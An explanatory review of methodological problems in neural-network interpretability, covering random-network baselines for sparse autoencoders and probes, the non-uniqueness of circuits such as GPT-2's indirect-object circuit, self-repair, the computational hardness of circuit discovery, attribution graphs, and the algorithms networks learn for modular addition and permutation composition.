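In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis did not correct for the large number of spots the scanner measured. If a researcher tests 10,000 spots and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false positive for each, about 500 will look significant by chance.

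*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. In an early one, from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps can still look plausible after researchers replace an image classifier's weights with random numbers. A map can't explain what a network has learned if it would look the same without that learning.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave SAEs the same kind of test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. They trained SAEs on both the trained and the random models, and automatically generated descriptions of a sample of latents.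 They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to recognise where the latent fires.

In many settings the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The SAEs' reconstructions were also similar in quality. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a stable representation. Scores then fell almost to chance. The measures therefore seem to respond largely to structure in the text, which a random network passes on.

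Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the input is already a sparse mixture of features, and random layers preserve this. Suppose a word's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active with the same strengths. An SAE can still find those features. A latent for the word "river" will have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

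The other explanation is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed structured data and pure noise separately through a small random network, the two sets of outputs were almost equally easy to describe sparsely, although the inputs were not. They found some support for both explanations in toy models, but did not establish which matters more in transformers.

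Their result is about the scores, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. So some latents reflect learned computation, but a high description score doesn't show which ones.

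The kind of data matters too. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A rare, meaningful word such as "serendipitous" is already present in the input, but the network has to compute a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, because it is not written in the list of moves.

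### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the language model intact and making part of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the dictionary's directions at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a milder version, they let the directions move but kept each one's similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or higher. They tested both versions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

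The milder version nearly matched ordinary SAEs on four common measures. For example, it scored 0.88 on how well descriptions of its latents predicted their activity, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The milder version also did as well as an ordinary SAE, or slightly better, in a test that edits facts by changing latents, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

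However, these directions are less random than they sound, because the milder version could still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to another direction learned in training. By comparison, two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Completely fixed random directions are a better control. They explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary SAE of the same type, and scored about 0.6 on editing, compared with about 0.73. But when the researchers chose the single best latent for detecting a concept, the random dictionary could do as well as the trained one. It had more than 73,000 latents, so some were likely to match any given concept by chance. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that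 an SAE has learned the right dictionary. Reconstruction and editing better distinguish the trained dictionary from the random one, though by less than one would hope.

### A statistical remedy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which they should report with its uncertainty and compare with what the same method finds in networks that lack the relevant learning. To do this for a probe, a researcher records its accuracy on the trained network, resets the weights at random many times, and trains a new probe on each random network. The probability of a result this good arising without learning is then estimated as

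p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to BERT, an early language model from Google, using probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers passed.

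BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might have detected it. The probes on the random networks also found real information about sentiment, because words such as "terrible" reveal the tone of a review and a random network passes much of that information on. The comparison measures how much the trained network adds to what was already in the words.

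In one experiment, researchers trained probes on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token vectors explained about 45 per cent of the variance before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The model had therefore learned something about location in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

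Randomizing the layers while keeping the original token vectors shows what the trained layers add, and partly trained networks can show when the model learned it. None of these controls can distinguish between two explanations that fit the same trained network equally well, which the paper describes as the deeper problem.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A probe can also succeed because of what it learns during its own training. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. To test a probe for nouns and verbs, for example, they could toss a coin to assign every word to group A or group B. "River" might always be in A and "table" always in B. Because the groups are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's group.

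Suppose the probe reaches 97 per cent accuracy on nouns and verbs. If it also reaches 95 per cent on the arbitrary groups, the probe is good at memorising words, and the 97 per cent is poor evidence that the network represents grammar. If it reaches only 60 per cent on the arbitrary groups, the evidence is much stronger. Researchers often prefer simple probes because they are less able to memorise, although a probe that is too simple can miss a property that the network represents in an unexpected form, as happened with the black and white discs in Othello.

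Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. Imagine a network that rates film reviews. Its word vectors come from a general language model, so they record whether a reviewer uses British or American spelling. Let s be the warmth of the review and b be +1 for British spelling and −1 for American. If the residual stream holds both, and the last layer computes

rating = 2s + 0b

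then a probe can read b perfectly, but the rating never depends on it. A report that the network "represents nationality" would be true in a sense, and would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether British reviewers get different ratings.

In the microprocessor, Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. None of them had a direct role in setting that brightness, and their activity probably followed the stages of the game. Someone who measured only the correlation would have been wrong about what these transistors do.

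An intervention would reveal the difference. In the film example, switching b from British to American leaves every rating the same, while changing s changes the ratings. The result is harder to interpret in a large model, because an unchanged output may mean either that the network does not use the property or that it has a second copy elsewhere.

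## Does a behaviour have one correct circuit?

Second copies of this kind cause more trouble when researchers look for circuits. They have found several circuits for the same behaviour in both toy networks and language models, but they usually speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour, as though it had only one.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described what has become the most studied circuit in a language model. The planted circuit for the Mary and John task was modelled on it. In this task, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", the indirect object. One can find the right name in three steps: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and give the remaining one.

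Wang and colleagues measured how well the model does this by subtracting the score of "John" from the score of "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the model gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3 per cent of them.

They then worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Finally, they ran the original sentence again, but replaced what one head sends directly to one later part of the network with what it had sent in the three-name version. If this replacement weakens the preference for "Mary", that route carries information about which name is correct.

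Three heads had a large direct effect in favour of the correct name. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers repeated the patching to find which earlier heads direct the name movers' attention, and which heads those depend on. They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
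|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token and induction | The second "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Subject-inhibition | The last word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | The last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | The last word | Lower the score of "Mary" |
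| Backup name mover | The last word | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are off |

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as that a name comes next, but removes information about which name. The difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's performance. The MLP blocks were left running, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the circuit describes only the attention heads' contribution.

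If the model rejects names that occur twice, as the circuit implies, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. To test this prediction, the researchers inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands over his gift. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This is good evidence for the three-step description, and it doesn't depend on any ablation.

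The circuit did badly on a stricter test. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should give the same result. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that break this rule and found some for which the two results differed by 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original preference for "Mary", so the full model had ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

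### How the ablation changes the score

The score of 87 per cent also depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested the circuit with other reasonable procedures in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, although their circuit also specifies which heads are connected. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone gave the correct name a larger advantage than the full model did. Scores fell when they replaced ablated activations with values from a single three-name sentence instead of averages, or when they did not restrict each head to the word at which it acts in the circuit.

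A circuit's score even depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's preference is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.5 for the model, so the score is 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average to 125 per cent.

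Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. This can happen when the full model's outputs for the two names are nearly equal, because the formula divides by the difference between them. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to compute that too. Replacing the output with its average keeps this information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

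They demonstrate this on the compiled transformer that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing this signal with its value from another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Setting the signal to zero destroys the position information, so by that test it is. An earlier study ran three circuit-finding tools that swap in values from other inputs, but graded them against the circuit defined by setting signals to zero, so they seemed to make mistakes. Graded against the matching circuit, all three were perfect. Even in a network this clean, which circuit is correct depends on how signals are removed.

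### Parts that take over

The backup name movers, by contrast, are a real property of the model. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the preference for the correct name fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over their function, and the researchers added eight of these to the circuit. They suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation in language models trained without dropout.

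The same paper uses a toy model to show why ablation can mislead. An input u passes through one component, whose output x normally equals u. A second component adds f, so the final output is

y = x + f

Under self-repair, f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. Under what the paper calls erasure, f is always −x. When u = 1, ablating the first component changes x from 1 to 0.

| | f before ablation | y before | f after ablation | y after |
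|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the first component leaves y unchanged in both cases. A researcher who measured only y would conclude that the component doesn't matter, even though it normally produces the entire output under self-repair. Measuring the second component as well distinguishes the two cases, because the ablation switches it on under self-repair and off under erasure.

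Neuroscientists know the problem from living brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region stopped the birds singing, while permanent damage to it caused only a temporary loss. The brief silencing had also disturbed other regions, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region did. The paper adds that the amount of self-repair in language models also varies from one input to another. Better experiments can detect and allow for compensation, but a complete explanation of a model that repairs itself still has to include the backup components.

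### Two circuits for XOR

Wang and colleagues worried that a model might run two circuits side by side and a researcher might find only one. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these formulas differ only in their intermediate steps. When A and B are both 1, "A or B" gives 1, while "A without B" and "B without A" give 0. Someone who can look inside a network should therefore be able to tell which formula it uses.

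This works only if the network uses just one. Consider a network with four neurons:

p = ReLU(A + B)

q = ReLU(A + B − 1)

r = ReLU(A − B)

s = ReLU(B − A)

output = ½(p − 2q) + ½(r + s)

| A | B | p | q | r | s | ½(p − 2q) | ½(r + s) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

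Suppose any output above ¼ counts as a 1. Without r and s, the network still computes XOR by the first formula, and without p and q it does so by the second. Each pair of neurons is a perfect circuit on its own, and the network contains both.

The neurons' roles can be ambiguous too. The value of p is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher treats anything above ½ as "on", p means "A or B", but with a threshold of 1½ it means "A and B". Both labels fit the network's output, because r and s already determine the answer.

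*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that even a small trained network can have tens of thousands of explanations for one behaviour. Méloux and colleagues studied an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and tried the two strategies that researchers use to explain larger models. The first, "where-then-what", finds a circuit and then interprets its parts. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

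The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts from an algorithm and searches for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, a researcher copies the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A network of this depth could implement 56 formulas for XOR. Méloux and colleagues tried only two of them and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

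When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one explanation with the first strategy.

These counts exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. Circuits did not have to be minimal, so adding a connection that made no difference could produce another perfect circuit. Networks that computed several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model uses its neurons for far more tasks than that. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

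### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for different circuits that do the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They trained an on–off switch for each of roughly 32,500 connections, so that the connections left on could do the task with all the others set to zero. In further searches, they penalised the reuse of connections to encourage different circuits. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, and both ranked the correct name above the wrong one every time. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

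Chen and colleagues argue that several mechanisms support the task while the model runs normally, rather than some being backups that become active only after an ablation. One of their own results gives some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the level of guessing between two names, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the network is switched off. A search over so many switches may partly assemble circuits that can do the task, whether or not the full model relies on them.

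Circuits can also look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then later "A B C" again, and must continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups' circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens made no difference.

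Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two separate rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The tests correctly found separate mechanisms. Much of the variety in the Pythia models therefore came from the search. When a tool removes connections one at a time, small differences in the data can determine which of the interchangeable ones it keeps.

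The answer also depends on the size of the components that make up the circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent from one extraction to the next, but ablating one task's circuit hurt performance on another task about as much as ablating that other task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent. Removing one behaviour while leaving the others alone requires a circuit that is both consistent and specific.

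### Matching any network to any algorithm

Another weakness of the what-then-where strategy is that it needs a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which read each variable off a direction or a few directions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any network matches any algorithm that solves the same task.

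The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input. Every layer must also have, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. The network must have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks, though the second and third can fail in some settings.

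Roughly, the translation can run the algorithm itself. A layer's activation still identifies the whole input, so the translation can recover that input and calculate what the algorithm would output after a given change to its variables. It then selects an activation that makes the network produce the same output. The match is perfect, but it gives no information about how the network computes.

Sutter and colleagues found something similar in practice when they trained translations between Pythia models and an algorithm for the indirect-object task, whose single variable records the order of the names. In a model with 410 million parameters, flexible enough translations gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random. Linear translations did so only when the model was fully trained. They also matched the algorithm to models too small to learn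 the task, so the match didn't require the fifth assumption.

However, the flexible translations failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the translations' own training, apparently because they had memorised names. Testing on new names is therefore a simple way to reject some false matches, though it can't show which of two translations that pass is right. Linear translations can also produce false matches, since some matched the algorithm more accurately than the model performed the task.

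### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a behaviour has a single best circuit, finding it may be impractical. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, different sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method could avoid such an exhaustive search. For multi-layer perceptrons, they proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, including the search for a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output on a single input. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case of these problems in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

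Their earlier paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), proves this by disguising a known hard problem as a circuit. The known problem is to decide, from a list of who knows whom, whether some k people all know one another. The proof builds a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances and two more. It contains a sufficient circuit of

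k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons exactly when such a group exists. For three people, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast way to find small circuits in any network would therefore be a fast way to find groups of acquaintances, which nobody has.

The problem remains hard even for a shallow network, and even if we accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still.

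The proofs concern worst cases, so they don't show that trained networks lack small circuits, or that they have several. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training may produce networks with a more helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. The proofs also don't establish how hard it is to find a circuit whose output is only approximately right, which is the kind researchers settle for when they accept 87 per cent.

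One easier problem that is still useful is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, and at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit that remained just before the last removal needs the last neuron removed. Adolfi and colleagues think that ACDC, the tool that did best on the planted circuits, succeeds because it solves a problem of this kind. Such a circuit may still contain many unnecessary parts, so two runs can easily produce different circuits.

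### Attribution graphs

The circuits described so far summarise a model's behaviour over many prompts. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace the computation on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method starts with a transcoder in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with this transcoder gives a replacement model, which computes with latents instead of neurons. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

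To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model in two ways. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run, and at each layer and position they add an error term:

error = real MLP output − transcoder's prediction

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one latent on another is the first latent's strength multiplied by a weight. The graph shows these effects as arrows from the words of the prompt, through the latents, to the answer. The researchers remove the weakest arrows.

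The exact match is little evidence of the explanation's quality, because the error terms guarantee it. An error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, so the graph can't show where its contribution came from. The graph also doesn't explain the copied attention patterns. In the indirect-object task, it could show that a head copied "Mary" but not why the head attended to "Mary", and most of Wang and colleagues' circuit explains that attention.

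By their own judgement, the Anthropic researchers got satisfying graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They thought even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism, and the published examples come mainly from the successes. The low success rate is only weak evidence that the model itself is disorderly, because the error terms and the missing account of attention are shortcomings of the method.

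A different transcoder would also produce a different graph, so the researchers checked their main findings by changing the corresponding activations in the original model. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, they found an intermediate step that represents Texas. Arora and colleagues later found a Texas step in another model, using neurons instead of a transcoder. The two graphs share no parts, but they describe the same route to the answer.

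### Narrowing the choice

One reply to all these results is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two circuits predict a model's behaviour equally well, a researcher could use whichever is more convenient. This view is reasonable for prediction, and it fits the interchangeable circuits in the Pythia models well. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour, because deleting one circuit achieves little if another can do the same job.

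Researchers can also demand more of an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it should account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. In the four-neuron XOR network, only the circuit with all four neurons would meet this standard. Neither pair of neurons would count as a complete explanation, because each pair still computes XOR when the other is removed.

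An intervention can also show what p means. If p stands for "A and B", the values 0 and 1 both mean "no", so swapping one for the other should never change the network's answer. But when both inputs are 0, changing p from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to ½, which counts as a 1. That rules out "A and B" and fits "A or B". So some of the ambiguity in small networks comes from weak tests, and better tests would remove it.

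Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning more generally. They advise researchers to state what operation a part performs, work out where rival accounts disagree, and choose an experiment that tests the disagreement. They describe a study in which the motor cortex was briefly silenced while mice prepared a movement. Activity recovered when one side was silenced, but did not recover in time when both were. Both experiments were needed to show that each side can restore the other. Hu and colleagues also advise looking for what stays the same when the details change, since a model's algorithm can be stable even if the parts that carry it out are not.

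How much ambiguity remains may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families, on questions that require two facts. Alternative sets of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

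## Do networks compute with clean algorithms or with many partial rules?

Even when researchers know which parts of a network produce a behaviour, they may not know what kind of procedure those parts carry out. The network might follow one general algorithm or combine many partial rules that each work for some inputs. Researchers have studied this mostly with arithmetic, because they can compare what they find with methods mathematicians already understand.

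### Addition on a circle

The best evidence that training can produce a clean algorithm comes from a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. It outputs the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

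The network turns each number into waves. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point for a + b. Sums above 112 simply go round the circle again, which takes care of the remainder. Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score:

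score of c = Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies

Each cosine equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise.

A sum modulo 5 shows the steps. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.809, −0.588) and (0.309, −0.951), and the identities give

cos = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

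sin = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

This is the point at 144 degrees, which represents 2, the correct answer. The scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The second frequency widens the gap between right and wrong answers. Extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113, where with a single frequency the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies. If they counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

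A weighted version of the scoring formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the formula's, the loss fell. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The unexplained part of the output was therefore mostly noise that made the network slightly worse. The fit was looser for individual neurons, but for 433 of the 512, waves of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

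The network first memorised the training pairs, and the circular algorithm formed gradually while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. The memorised answers faded only after the algorithm had formed. Training included weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. Without this or a similar pressure, the networks never generalised. Barez and colleagues describe a later account in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This account correctly predicted that a network can lose its general solution if training continues on too few examples.

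### One method or two?

Other networks seemed to have learned a different method for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found the Clock. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network could not adjust them, it used what they called the Pizza. It averages the points for a and b and works from the midpoint, which lies inside the circle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out step by step, this changes the score to

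score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two points move apart and reaches zero when they are opposite. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with only one circle left and 91.4 per cent with three. On each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

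Many of the networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. All of these networks did the task perfectly, so they may contain other clean algorithms that nobody has worked out.

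In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. The inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc in one of the original Clock networks and one of the original Pizza networks. They conclude that the Clock, as described, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

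In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe more abstractly what the networks have in common. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that includes the answer, and combining several such sets leaves only one candidate. The Chinese remainder theorem works in a similar way. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

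Zhong and colleagues measured real differences between their networks' outputs, so whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. But the networks had only one layer and a few thousand possible inputs, and researchers who could inspect every weight still disagreed about how they worked. A similar disagreement about a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model is messy.

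### Rival explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Researchers made clearer mistakes about networks that learned to combine permutations. Given two reorderings of five items, the network has to name the single reordering that matches doing one after the other, an operation called group multiplication. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. The paper supported this with an analysis of the weights and with ablations.

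Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in a simple calculation of whether a shuffle is odd or even. Instead, neurons sort shuffles into families called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send item 1 to place 5. A neuron for this family gets an input of zero if the combined shuffle belongs to the family, so it can fire only if the shuffle does not belong. Enough neurons of this kind rule out every wrong answer. This also explains the strange result that replacing ReLU with the absolute value function made the networks more accurate.

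Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that each explanation correctly described a property of single neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. In their account, the network's matrices permute a small set of vectors, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners, and both earlier observations follow from this. They also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing those tests had therefore been only weak evidence for the coset explanation.

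### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less work. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible, so omitting something important weakens the result.

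Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Proofs of the models' accuracy were shorter when they used more of this explanation, but the minimum accuracy they guaranteed was lower.

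| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee also depends on how skilfully researchers write the proof. A proof about as long as the one in the last row, but with a cruder way of adding up two error terms, guaranteed only 34.9 per cent.

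The biggest obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. One simple pattern accounted for nearly all of the head's attention, with only tiny deviations. But the pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each with small irregularities. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors don't build up like this in the real network, but the researchers knew no short explanation for why, and they suspect that often none exists. If so, part of the reason a network works would have no compact explanation, which would be a limit of the model. They suggest that arguments about typical errors, instead of worst-case ones, might avoid the problem.

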